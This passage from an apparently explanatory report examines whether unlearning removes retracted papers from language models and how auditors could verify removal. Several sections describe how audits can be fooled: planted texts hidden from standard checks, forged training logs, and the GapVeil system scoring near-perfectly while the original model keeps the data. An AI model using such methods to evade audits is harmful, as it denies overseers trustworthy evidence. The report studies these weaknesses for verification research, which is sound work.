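| Olmo 3 (7B) | None | – | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| | Gradient difference | Set 1 | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
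| | Gradient difference | Set 2 | 54.9 | 44.1 | 68.3 | 56.0 |
| | NPO | Set 1 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| | NPO | Set 2 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | None | – | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| | Gradient difference | Set 1 | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| | Gradient difference | Set 2 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 87.0 | 63.4 |
| | NPO | Set 1 | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
| | NPO | Set 2 | 44.4 | 1.8 | 80.8 | 56.4 |

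After Olmo 3 was trained by gradient difference to unlearn the questions in set 1, its accuracy on them fell from 87.9% to 44.6%, while its accuracy on set 2 fell only from 84.6% to 78.5%. When questioned in different words, the model still gave most of the retracted claims. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns but leave the claims in place.

The main exception is NPO on Llama 3. Training on set 1 lowered scores on both sets, with a larger drop on set 2. But the MMLU score also dropped from 64.8 to 51.1, and accuracy on the cited papers from 83.7% to 66.2%, so the model had lost much more than the retracted claims.

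Accuracy also fell too far to count as forgetting. When training used set 2, accuracy on that set fell to 1.8%, or seven right answers in 390. Guessing would score about 36% with the mix of formats in the computer-science part, if each assertion-and-reason question has four possible answers. A model that had never learned the claims should do at least as well as guessing. This model was either avoiding the right answer, which requires some trace of it, or no longer answering in the required form.

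Gradient difference on Olmo 3 gave a second, milder exception. Training on set 2 cut accuracy on set 1 from 87.9% to 54.9%, though accuracy on the cited papers also fell by 19 points. Many of the wrong answers were near misses, as a looser score that counts shared words fell only from 94.7 to 82.5. This fits a fault that Paul and colleagues noticed in the computer-science part, where a model often judged the assertion and the reason correctly but no longer recognised that one explained the other.

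### Evidence that the claims survive

The clearest sign of surface suppression comes from the true-or-false questions in the computer-science part. After gradient difference on set 1, Olmo 3 got 67% of the set 1 questions wrong, which is worse than chance, but none of the 101 in set 2. Training had apparently reversed the model's verdicts on particular sentences without removing the underlying claims. Correct answers to multiple-choice questions were much harder to suppress, and the model got 15% of those in set 1 wrong.

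Paul and colleagues also measured how far each answer's loss had moved:

drift = loss after unlearning − loss before unlearning.

For the retracted papers, gradient difference on set 1 (the trained answers) produced a drift of 3.53 on that set and 0.15 on the other (the reworded answers). If the loss is the usual average per token, the typical probability of a token fell to about 3% of its earlier value in the trained answers and to 86% in the reworded ones.

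A membership inference test gave a similar result. The test uses the least probable 20% of tokens in each answer, on the theory that even these are fairly probable in text a model has trained on. Its score, called the AUC, is 0.5 if the test separates trained text from unfamiliar text no better than chance, and 1 if it separates them perfectly. After unlearning, the AUC was 0.51 for the questions the model had unlearned, but still 0.82 for questions that put the same claims in other words.

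After training on set 2, the drift on set 1 was also small, at 0.33, even though accuracy on set 1 had fallen by a third. Evidently, a modest shift in probabilities can flip many answers when questions have only a few options, so a low score on such questions is weaker evidence of forgetting than it appears.

Unlearning had some effect beyond the fixed formats. Paul and colleagues asked Olmo 3 fifty open questions about the computer-science claims. Gradient difference made the right answers less likely but did not erase them from the model. It raised the average loss on those answers from 1.39 to 2.59, which corresponds to a fall in typical token probability from 25% to 7.5%.

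Papers whose claims faded in both sets tended to have fewer citations than papers whose claims faded only in the trained set. This fits the earlier finding that many other texts support a well-known claim. However, the comparison covers only the computer-science papers, and a paper with many questions has more chances to show an error in both sets.

### How far to trust the result

It is unclear which kind of training produced the retracted-paper results, because the body of the paper describes full-parameter unlearning while the table's caption says LoRA. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. If the caption is right, the original parameters are unchanged, and removing the added ones would undo the unlearning. The main finding probably doesn't depend on which kind was used, because the computer-science part reports both. Gradient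 difference on set 1 left Olmo 3 with 58.2% on the trained set and 88.2% on the other under LoRA, compared with 55.6% and 87.1% under full-parameter unlearning.

A bigger problem is that there is no comparison with a model trained without the papers, so nobody knows how far accuracy should fall. Some of the questions are easy to work out without having read the papers. One asks what happens when developers train a multilingual model further on English job titles only, and the answer is that it gets better at English and worse at other languages. If a model that had never trained on the retracted papers could answer 75% of set 2, Olmo 3's 78.5% would be close to success.

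Paul and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the model had learned the claims and wasn't just reasoning its way to the answers. First, Olmo 3's average loss was 0.24 on the benchmark's questions and 3.88 on 97 questions from papers published in 2025, which were too new to be in the corpus. But they had kept a benchmark question only if Olmo 3 could already answer it, and they don't report screening the newer questions the same way, so part of the gap may come from the screening. Second, they put the options of ten multiple-choice questions in every possible order. The model answered 227 of the 240 versions correctly before unlearning and 114 afterwards. That rules out a habit of picking a particular position, but a model that worked out the answers by reasoning would also pass.

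Llama 3's results add to the doubt. Meta has not disclosed the model's training corpus, and the screening used Olmo 3's answers, yet Llama 3 got 84.6% and 76.2% right before any unlearning. It may have trained on the same papers, or many of the questions may be answerable without them. Even for Olmo 3, a paper in Dolma is likely but not certain to have been in the training corpus, because Dolma served earlier models in the family and Olmo 3 took its papers from a new crawl of PDFs.

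The result also doesn't cover most obscure papers, because the screening excluded every claim that the model couldn't state, and a model usually can't state an obscure paper's claims. The scores on background details may be too high, since the methods could train the model on the retain questions. Olmo 3's score on these questions rose from 87.9% to 91.8% after gradient difference on set 1. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters may not represent the far larger ones that most people use.

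Better training questions might improve the results. Peleg and colleagues first trained with an existing set of questions about the Challenger disaster, and after NPO the model still revealed 96% of the facts in answer to at least one question. They then wrote new training questions, including reversed ones and many paraphrases, along with retain questions on closely related subjects. With these, the share of facts revealed fell to 12% for NPO and from 16% to 4% for gradient difference. Their own method, which trains the model to refuse, reached zero, and only RMU stayed at 100%. In the retracted part of SciUnlearn, each set has fewer than three questions per claim, so the failures there may be partly due to too little training data.

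The better questions didn't prevent all damage. On knowledge the model should have kept, NPO lowered average accuracy from 51.1% to 39.8%, though the refusal method left it at 50.5%. With the older questions, gradient difference had cut accuracy on general knowledge from 86% to 64%, and on other facts about the Challenger shuttle from 44% to zero. Training on those questions with most of the methods also left the model unable to identify the first repeated letter in the word "Challenger". A model that unlearned the Harlow trial in the same way might lose sound knowledge about sea buckthorn or placebo-controlled trials.

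The retain term also matters for general ability. When Paul and colleagues applied NPO without it to Olmo 3, using set 2 of the computer-science questions, the model's MMLU score fell from 58.8 to 27.7, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

### What repeated requests do to a model

About nineteen retraction notices come out each day, so a developer who unlearned each paper as its notice appeared would have to apply these methods to the same model thousands of times. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on only five requests, each to forget two of TOFU's fictitious authors. The table shows a combined score for the knowledge the model should have kept.

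| Method | Before | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.599 | 0.524 | 0.467 | 0.288 | 0.274 | 0.159 |
| Training to refuse | 0.599 | 0.562 | 0.248 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| NPO | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.568 | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.496 |
| SimNPO | 0.599 | 0.537 | 0.520 | 0.470 | 0.456 | 0.463 |

Refusal training had the second-best score after one request and the worst from the second request on, so a test with a single request gives little idea of how a method will perform over repeated requests. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared handling the same requests in sequence and separately, at a similar level of forgetting. The model lost more of its abilities when the requests were handled in sequence, and the difference grew with each request.

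One reason is that every request changes the same parameters, so a new update can undo an earlier deletion or add to the damage done by earlier updates. To prevent this, Belieni and colleagues record which activation patterns the earlier forget sets produced, and remove from each new update any part that would affect those patterns. This raised the final score from 0.159 to 0.461 for gradient ascent and from 0.496 to 0.532 for NPO.

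However, the remedy uses up room in the model. Each request can reserve up to 256 directions in each layer, and many layers of the tested model have only 2,048. If every request reserved all 256, those layers would be full after eight requests, which is less than half a day's worth of retractions. Reserving fewer directions allows more requests but protects earlier deletions less well.

In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested up to 300 successive unlearning requests, each for a short invented text that they had first trained the model on. They tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

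| Method, after 300 requests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, never trained on the texts | 66.0 | 58.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 62.2 | 47.1 |
| NPO, no retain term | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| FIT | 65.6 | 57.0 |

Gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the damage to overlap between requests, which repeatedly makes the model less likely to produce the words they share. Retracted papers would overlap heavily, since most reports of medical trials contain "patients", "placebo" and "significant". The team's own method, FIT, drops passages that repeat earlier requests, picks a gentler or harsher algorithm for each new request, and changes only the most relevant quarter of the layers. FIT kept the model's abilities almost intact, but its forgetting still became less accurate. On a scale where 1 means matching the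 reference model on the texts to be forgotten, it scored 0.90 after 60 requests and 0.73 after 300.

Preserving a model's other abilities often makes unlearning less complete. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that after four unlearning requests on news articles, SimNPO had lost 37% of the knowledge it should have kept. A modified version lost only 3%, but its forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60 over the same four requests.

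At nineteen a day, 300 requests cover about sixteen days of retractions. For longer sequences, the best evidence comes from knowledge editing, which replaces one fact with another instead of deleting it. The methods in these tests treat a weight matrix *W* as a lookup table. They add a change, Δ, so that the internal code for a subject, *k*, leads to a new value, *v*:

(*W* + Δ) · *k* = *v*.

They choose Δ to disturb the other entries as little as possible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied up to 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. Two standard methods failed after 2,000 edits made one after another. The new facts no longer took hold, and the model's general language ability dropped sharply. When the researchers calculated all 10,000 edits together as a single change, the model stayed usable.

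If a method doesn't account for earlier edits, the worst-case size of the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits, so 10,000 edits can move the matrix five times as far as 2,000. If it accounts for them in the usual way, the growth is logarithmic. Liu and colleagues derived an update that gives the same matrix as the single calculation even when edits arrive one at a time, and its worst case doesn't grow with the number of edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated edits gradually disrupt the directions in the weight matrices on which general abilities depend most. Protecting those directions preserved much of the model's ability through as many as 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) also reached 20,000 by choosing different layers for different facts, while rival methods often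 produced broken text or lost their earliest edits.

Collapse after thousands of changes is therefore avoidable, at least for editing. It is unknown whether the same remedies work for deletion, which, unlike editing, has no definite target. A developer can also avoid long sequences of changes by collecting requests and handling them in periodic rounds, as *ICCU* (2026) recommends. Such batching also makes retraining affordable, but in both cases requests must wait for the next round.

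### Whether suppression is enough

If users never see a retracted claim, it may not matter that the parameters still encode it. The abstract of *Can Large Language Models Truly Forget Scientific Claims?*, an earlier version of Paul and colleagues' paper, calls for models to "selectively suppress" obsolete claims. In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) argue more generally that the aim should be to promptly stop a model from giving out problematic information without losing anything else, and that erasing the information is only one way to do this.

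Their system is a filter in front of an unchanged model. A second, small model, *U*, turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter stores these lists for all the forget requests, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, and compares each new question *x* with them:

*s* = maxᵢ cos(*U*(*x*), *U*(*f*ᵢ)).

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If *s* is below a threshold, the model answers normally; otherwise, the user gets a refusal. Each new request is stored as one more list and takes effect immediately. Because the model never changes, thousands of requests can't degrade it. Bae and colleagues trained *U* to recognise paraphrases and to distinguish similar-looking questions with different meanings.

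For these reasons, a filter is a better way to suppress a retracted claim than gradient difference or NPO. SciUnlearn suggests that those methods, as developers usually apply them, leave the claim in the model, as a filter does, and they can also damage the model. Developers could use a filter during the wait of up to fourteen months before a yearly retraining removes a paper.

But this filter checks only the question, and the retracted claim can still appear in the answer. The filter would catch "By how much did sea buckthorn cut migraine attacks?" but could easily miss "Which herbal remedies are worth trying for migraine?", and the model might then recommend sea buckthorn because of the fabricated trial. A lower threshold would catch that question too, along with many harmless ones about other remedies. It might also block the most important question to answer, "Did a journal retract the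 Harlow trial?"

Belieni and colleagues tested an earlier system called O³, which switches on a trained add-on only when a detector recognises a forbidden question. Over five requests on TOFU, the 1-billion-parameter model kept nearly all its other knowledge but still reproduced 84% of the tokens in the answers it should have forgotten, against 97% before unlearning. This was probably because the unmodified model answered every question that the detector missed.

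A claim can also do harm without appearing in the output. If someone asks a model to choose a dose, rank treatments or plan a new trial, the 41% could influence the result. Checking the answers as well as the questions would catch the number but not a decision based on it. Suppression is therefore easier to defend when people mainly use the model to look up findings than when they rely on it for judgement.

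A company that hosts its own model can put every question through a filter, but anyone can download Olmo 3 or Llama 3 and run it without one. Suppression in a downloadable model therefore has to be in the parameters, and it has to survive further training by whoever downloads the model.

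## What would count as proof that a paper is gone

The case against removal rests partly on the premise that nobody can verify whether a method that takes less computation than retraining has worked. How far that is true depends on the kind of evidence, and most kinds are much better at showing that removal failed than that it succeeded. If a model recites three paragraphs of the Harlow trial after its developer announced that the paper was gone, that alone proves the developer wrong. If it recites nothing, it may have lost the paper, or it may never have memorised it.

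### Asking the model

The simplest check is to ask the model about sea buckthorn and migraine. How to interpret the answer depends on what the developer promised. If the promise was to remove the trial's influence, an answer of 41% doesn't show that the influence remains, because a model retrained without the trial would also give that figure. A model that refuses to discuss the subject differs from the retrained one. If the promise was to remove the claim itself, a single answer of 41% shows that the promise was not kept.

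An answer without the figure is weak evidence either way, because the model may still give it when the question is reworded, as often happened in SciUnlearn, or asked in another language. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated the TOFU questions into four more languages. When they taught a model the facts in Turkish and made it unlearn them in English, its score on the Turkish questions fell only from 99 to 44. When they taught the facts in Chinese, unlearning in English did not measurably change the model's score of 82 on the Chinese questions.

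A tester can also give the model the start of a passage and see whether it supplies the rest. A correct completion is stronger evidence that the model retains the paper when the missing text is hard to guess. Che and colleagues measured this with short planted strings. Guessing without the trained model reproduced 32% of the strings that carried less than about nine bits of information, and none of the 39 that carried more. A percentage carries well under nine bits, so a model that completes "sea buckthorn cut attacks by" with "41%" could be guessing. Reproducing a long sentence in the trial's own odd wording is much better evidence.

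Different checks can also give opposite results on the same model. Che and colleagues planted texts in small language models and found that each of the usual audits missed at least one text. A test based on the loss perfectly distinguished texts of one kind from unfamiliar writing, yet a list of sixteen guesses contained the right text in only one case out of sixteen. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to unlearn two planted texts until a standard checking program reported that both were forgotten. The program was right about one text, whose recovery rate fell from 92% to 2% in one of the models. The researchers could still recover the other text by a different method in at least 81% of attempts.

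These were built deliberately, and the second required control of the training run. They are evidence of what a dishonest developer could hide from an inspector. Ordinary unlearning may leave less behind, or leave it in more obvious places.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether a paper was in the training data without requiring the model to reproduce it. The tester gives the model the whole paper and measures the probability the model assigns to the text. Training on a text raises its probability, so an unexpectedly high value suggests that the paper was in the corpus. It is hard to know what value to expect, because the probability also depends on the wording. Any model will assign a high probability to a report full of stock phrases, while rare chemical names can keep the probability low even if the model trained on the paper.

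Some tests try to correct for this with the target model alone, for instance by looking only at the least probable tokens, or by comparing the loss with how far a compression program can shrink the text. Others bring in a reference model that never trained on the paper:

score = (1/*T*) · Σₜ [log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens; target) − log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens; reference)].

*T* is the number of tokens in the paper. If the text of the Harlow trial is easy to predict, both models assign it a high probability and the difference is near zero.

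Many published results for membership tests look better than they should, because the testers used texts from before a model's cut-off date as members of the corpus and later texts as non-members. The two groups differ in subject and vocabulary, and on some of these benchmarks, simple classifiers that don't use the model at all do better than the best membership tests. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, removed that difference. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2, an Allen Institute model with 1 billion parameters. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they chose one at random to insert into the training data. Their reference was the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, a closer match than any real tester would have.

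The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document of each pair inserted once. Insertion raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.022 per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. Training on a document once usually raises its probability, but documents vary so much that this increase rarely shows whether a particular document was inserted. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the absent documents, the test detected 3.8% of those present. A refined score that allows for the noise in each document raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test detected more than 1.6%.

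Scientific papers were among the hardest documents to identify. With a threshold set for arXiv papers alone, the test caught 5.5% of them, or 12.5% with the refined score, compared with 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange under their own threshold. Inserting similar papers also affects the result. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, and the arXiv papers that the researchers had held back became more probable by 0.042 per token, nearly twice the 0.023 that insertion itself added. A tester who compared two models on the Harlow trial alone could easily mistake the effect of other herbal medicine trials for the effect of this one.

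The test detected papers more often when they were repeated, catching 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These figures are rough because each rests on about 100 pairs. Later training also weakens the trace. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. It is unclear how well these results apply to larger models, or to a paper from the main training stage with trillions of tokens after it.

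*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) cites three earlier studies, from 2024 and 2025, for the view that membership inference gives weak and confounded signals on language models.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a journal editor thinks it equally likely that the Harlow trial was or wasn't in a model's training corpus. A test flags 60% of the papers that are present and 50% of those that are absent, and it doesn't flag the trial. The probability that the trial is present is now

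(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.44.

The clean result has moved the editor from 50% to 44%. The same calculation for two of Banaei and colleagues' results gives:

| Test | Flags if present | Flags if absent | Chance present after a clean result | Chance present after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The editor's test | 60% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| OLMo 2, one insertion | 3.8% | 1% | 49% | 79% |
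| OLMo 2, eight insertions | 79% | 1% | 18% | 99% |

With one insertion, the stricter OLMo 2 test is even worse than the editor's test at showing that a paper was not in the training data, because it hardly ever flags anything. Its flags are more informative, but only if the paper was fairly likely to be in the data to begin with. If one paper in 500 had been in the data, more than 99 of every 100 flagged papers would not have been.

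A clean result is even weaker evidence after unlearning. Most membership tests measure the same loss that gradient ascent and similar methods increase, so the developer has in effect trained the model to pass, as happened in SciUnlearn. A fair check has to start with the original model, because if the test couldn't detect the Harlow trial there, a clean result after unlearning provides no information.

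Groups of papers are much easier to test, because small shifts add up. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at the usual 5% significance level. If the reference is a checkpoint from before the training stage, 87 pairs are needed. An auditor could use this kind of test to check whether a developer left out a year's retractions, but would need a set of similar papers that were certainly absent from the training data. A developer who left out most of the list but overlooked the Harlow trial would probably pass.

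### Looking inside the model

If content can survive without appearing in the output, an auditor can look for it in the activations. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell whether a text belonged to the forget set, using the model's activations before and after unlearning.

Let *Y* be 1 for a text in the forget set and 0 otherwise, and let *B* and *U* be the activations before and after unlearning. The information that the original model's activations carry about *Y* splits into two parts:

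*I*(*Y*; *B*) = information found only in *B* + information shared by *B* and *U*.

The part found only in *B* is what unlearning erased. The shared part is residual knowledge, and it can be at most one bit because *Y* has only two values. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on TOFU:

| Method | Similarity of outputs to a retrained model's (1 = same) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
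|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Retraining leaves almost no residual knowledge, which suggests that the probes detect real traces of training. The unlearning methods SimNPO and RMU look equally good when judged by the model's outputs, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual knowledge. Measuring residual knowledge was also better than a standard membership test at predicting how easily further training could undo the unlearning.

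A low score still does not prove removal. RMU did best here but failed Peleg and colleagues' reversed questions completely. Goel and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, so a high value is grounds for rejecting a claim of removal, but a low one may only mean that the probe missed something.

An audit that reads only a model's final layer, from which Goel and colleagues calculated residual knowledge, can miss knowledge that remains in earlier layers. Xiang and colleagues compared models layer by layer and found that unlearning had left the early and middle layers almost unchanged. It had acted mainly on the later layers, where a model turns its internal representation into words of a particular language. They restored about half of the unlearned knowledge in one model and 90% in another by intervening in the activations, with no further training. Unlearning had evidently blocked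 the models from expressing the facts but had not erased them.

A probe would also be difficult to apply to one paper. Training it takes many examples, and the Harlow trial supplies perhaps a few hundred sentences. The probe could learn to recognise them by their subject, since any model represents a sentence about sea buckthorn differently from one about tax law. TOFU avoids this problem because the authors to forget and the authors to keep are similar invented people. For a real paper, the auditor would need comparison sentences from similar trials that were never in the corpus.

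### Training the model a little further

Relearning is the quick return of forgotten content after a little more training, even on harmless text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) investigated what kind of text brings the content back. They took a Llama 2 model that had learned TOFU's facts, made it unlearn ten authors, and checked that it no longer gave their full names. Then they trained it either on questions about the same ten authors' birthplaces, occupations and so on, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors.

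After 50 steps of gradient ascent, extra training on the first set recovered none of the forgotten names, even though its questions contained them, but a few updates on the second set brought them back. The form of the sentences mattered more than their subject, probably because similar sentences change the parameters in similar directions. In one experiment on Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as passages about the books.

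For the Harlow trial, a tester could train the model on sentences such as "Feverfew cut migraine attacks by 12%" and then ask about sea buckthorn. If the model gives the 41% figure again, it had only suppressed the claim, but it may have learned the figure from the reviews rather than from the trial's own text. To find out, the tester would have to give the same extra training to a model retrained without that text and see whether the figure appears there too.

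Whether extra training brings the content back depends on the texts used and on when the tester checks. Yoon and colleagues found that recovery rises and falls during this training, so a tester who checks only at the end can miss the peak. They also found that paraphrasing the forget set into many different forms before unlearning makes relearning much harder. This may mean that the content is removed more thoroughly, or only that the model is better protected against this particular test.

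### Comparing with a retrained model

All these tests are more informative when their results are compared with those from a model that never trained on the paper. Che and colleagues prove that nobody can measure how much a text has affected a model's predictions by querying that model alone, however many questions they ask, because the effect is the difference between that model and one trained without the text.

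The reference doesn't have to match the original run exactly. Banaei and colleagues tried another of the institute's runs, which used the same data in a different random order. Its advantage over chance was 92% as large as the exact match's. But they needed to repeat only one stage of training, because none of the documents had appeared in earlier stages. If a paper could have appeared anywhere in the corpus, researchers have to train the reference from scratch.

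A developer who has paid for that reference already owns a model without the paper, and might as well release it. The comparison makes more sense as a way to test a cheap method on a few examples before relying on it for others. The usual standard for such a test is that, for any set *M* of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ *M*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ *M*] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by about 10%. With ε = 50, one can be five thousand billion billion times the other, which is no guarantee at all.

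Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) turn this definition into an experiment in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. They divide the candidate data into batches, train a model on a random half of the batches together with other data, and make it unlearn that half. Then they use the final model to guess which half it was, and repeat this many times. If they guess right more often than a given ε allows, the true ε must be larger.

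Common methods such as gradient ascent often had an ε above 50 or 60 on small photographs and Shakespeare's text. For two methods with mathematical guarantees, the experiment gave very small lower bounds. These are consistent with the guarantees but don't confirm them, since a cleverer guesser might produce higher bounds. The experiment evaluates a procedure over many runs, so it can't show whether one particular model still retains the Harlow trial. Repeating it with a large language model would take many times more computation than retraining.

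### The same parameters from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) argues that finished parameters can never prove removal. Quite different batches can have the same average gradient, or nearly the same. For each step in which the model trained on the Harlow trial, a developer could therefore look for a batch without the trial that leads to the same parameters. If the search succeeds, training without the trial could have produced the finished model. By any definition that considers only the parameters, the model has then unlearned the trial, even though nobody has changed its parameters.

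In the two-parameter model from earlier, the "paper" moved the parameters from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Another document with *u* = 2, *v* = 0 and a correct answer of 1 has the same effect, because the error is 1 and half the error times *u* is 1. Every later step then starts from the same place, so the final parameters are also the same, and nobody can tell from them which document the model trained on.

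Thudi and colleagues extend the argument to training logs. A verifier can check a log of checkpoints and batches by recomputing some of the steps and comparing the results. But processors round numbers differently, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies, and a forged log only needs to stay within them. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can demonstrate at most that it ran a particular unlearning algorithm, and only if outsiders can inspect the run.

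Different data can produce the same parameters. How much this matters depends on whether anyone could find suitable substitutes, and Thudi and colleagues report doing so for standard models and datasets. For the smaller Olmo 3, a verifier with a loose tolerance might accept a forgery, because the Harlow trial is only 0.19% of its batch and swapping it for another medical paper would change the step very little. An exact match sounds hopeless, since the substitute batch would have to match 7 billion slopes at once. Abdullah X's replay system matched its standard bit for bit, which suggests that a verifier could sometimes require an exact match, at least for training on a single processor.

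A forger must also be able to choose the batches. An honest developer shuffles the documents at random, which would almost never produce a batch that imitates another one. A developer could give up that choice by publishing a fingerprint of the corpus, then taking the random order from a source it doesn't control.

The argument shows that finished parameters alone cannot prove a paper is gone. It is a weaker objection to the definition of exact unlearning given earlier, which requires every possible model to have the right probability, not just that retraining could have produced the model. The argument hardly matters for a plagiarised paper, because the original can supply nearly the same training steps.

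### Attesting to the training run

If no one can prove from the finished model what it was trained on, the developer can keep evidence from the training run. The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of a file or a whole corpus. Once the developer publishes the fingerprint, any later change to the data would produce a different one, revealing the change.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a certificate built from a chain of such records, which the developer can extend but not rewrite. A verifier could use it to check whether a given text was in the training data. The certificate offers full protection only if the verifier has both the model and the training data. Anyone with that data can search it directly for the Harlow trial, and the certificate then serves to show that the published corpus is the one the developer used.

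Companies that keep their data secret would need a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a corpus and a set of parameters, then proves that training on that corpus produced those parameters. An auditor can later request a calculation on the committed material, such as a search for a distinctive sentence from the trial. This would address the objection from Thudi and colleagues, who recommend verifiable computation.

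The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. According to the survey, training is substantially harder to prove than a single answer because it is long, often random and orders of magnitude more complex. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says that the gradients, the optimizer's records and the random sampling all add to what has to be proved, though recent systems have made progress. *ZKPROV* (2025) doesn't try to verify the complete training process and focuses on showing that a model's data came from approved sources. That could be useful if someone had already removed retracted papers from the approved dataset.

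Even a perfect proof can't rule out copies of the paper that the search missed. A search for one PDF's fingerprint, for example, won't find a second copy that differs by a comma. The proof must also cover training from the random starting parameters onward, as well as any model that wrote synthetic text for the corpus. The developer has to start keeping the necessary records before training, because they can't be recreated afterwards.

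### Evidence of deletion without removal

Tiwary and colleagues try to build the evidence into unlearning itself. They judged eleven methods by four criteria. A method should make the model forget the requested data and keep its other knowledge. Outsiders shouldn't be able to tell from the answers what the model has unlearned. Finally, the provider should be able to show that the requested data are gone, which Tiwary and colleagues call auditability. They measure it with the gap

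*G* = average over the answer's tokens of [log *p*(original model) − log *p*(unlearned model)].

A method is auditable if *G* is reliably larger for the requested data than for everything else.

None of the eleven methods met all four criteria. NPO failed because it damaged other knowledge. Training the model to prefer refusals met every criterion except secrecy, because the refusals revealed the deleted topics. That may not be a serious fault for a retracted paper, since the journal has announced the retraction and it does no harm if people notice that a developer acted on it. The results also depend on the test. With the largest model and the smallest deletion request, a variant of gradient ascent scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on every criterion.

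Tiwary and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The first stage, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model further until *G* reaches about 6 for the data requested for removal and stays near zero for the rest. The second, GapVeil, produces the answers that users see. The original model drafts an answer, and the software calculates *G* for it. If *G* is too large, the software rejects the draft, blocks the words that appeared in it, and has the original model try again. On the largest TOFU request, the remedy raised the average score for kept knowledge from 0.63 to 0.96 and the score for secrecy from 0.75 to 0.99, with auditability close to perfect. But on a set of news articles, the score for kept knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

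Every answer in this system still comes from the original model, which was trained on the data requested for removal and has never unlearned them. The unlearned copy serves only as a detector. The provider can therefore produce an almost flawless audit score while the original model retains everything it learned from those data. The score is evidence only that the two models' parameters differ. The system may still work well as a filter, and it checks the answer, which a filter on questions can't do.

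Actually removing a paper might score badly on this measure. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on a document once raised its log-probability by about 0.022 per token, so retraining without an obscure paper should produce a gap of roughly that size. A gap of 0.022 makes each token about 2% less probable, while GapWiden's target of 6 makes it about 400 times less probable. The two figures come from different models, but they are so far apart that a developer who really retrained without the Harlow trial would score far lower than one who trained a detector to react to it.

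### Who can run each test

| Evidence | Access required | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and attempts to elicit the text | Asking questions | Any user |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities and, preferably, a close reference model | Anyone, for a downloadable model; otherwise the developer and any customers to whom it reveals the probabilities |
| Relearning | Training the model further | Anyone, for a downloadable model; otherwise the developer and any customers whom it allows to do so |
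| Residual knowledge | Activations before and after unlearning | The developer, unless both versions are public |
| Tiwary and colleagues' gap | Token probabilities before and after unlearning | The developer, unless both versions are public |
| Retrained reference | The corpus, the code and enough processors | The developer; well-funded outsiders, for a fully open model |
| Attested training | Records made during the run | The developer, and any verifier it gives them to |

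A developer can let outsiders check its work by publishing the model from before and after the removal, but Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with both sets of weights could compare them to recover the deleted data. This is a serious objection to publishing both versions when the data is personal. A retracted paper, however, is normally still on the journal's website, so this risk gives a developer little reason to withhold the two versions from an auditor.

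## Removing a paper from a search index

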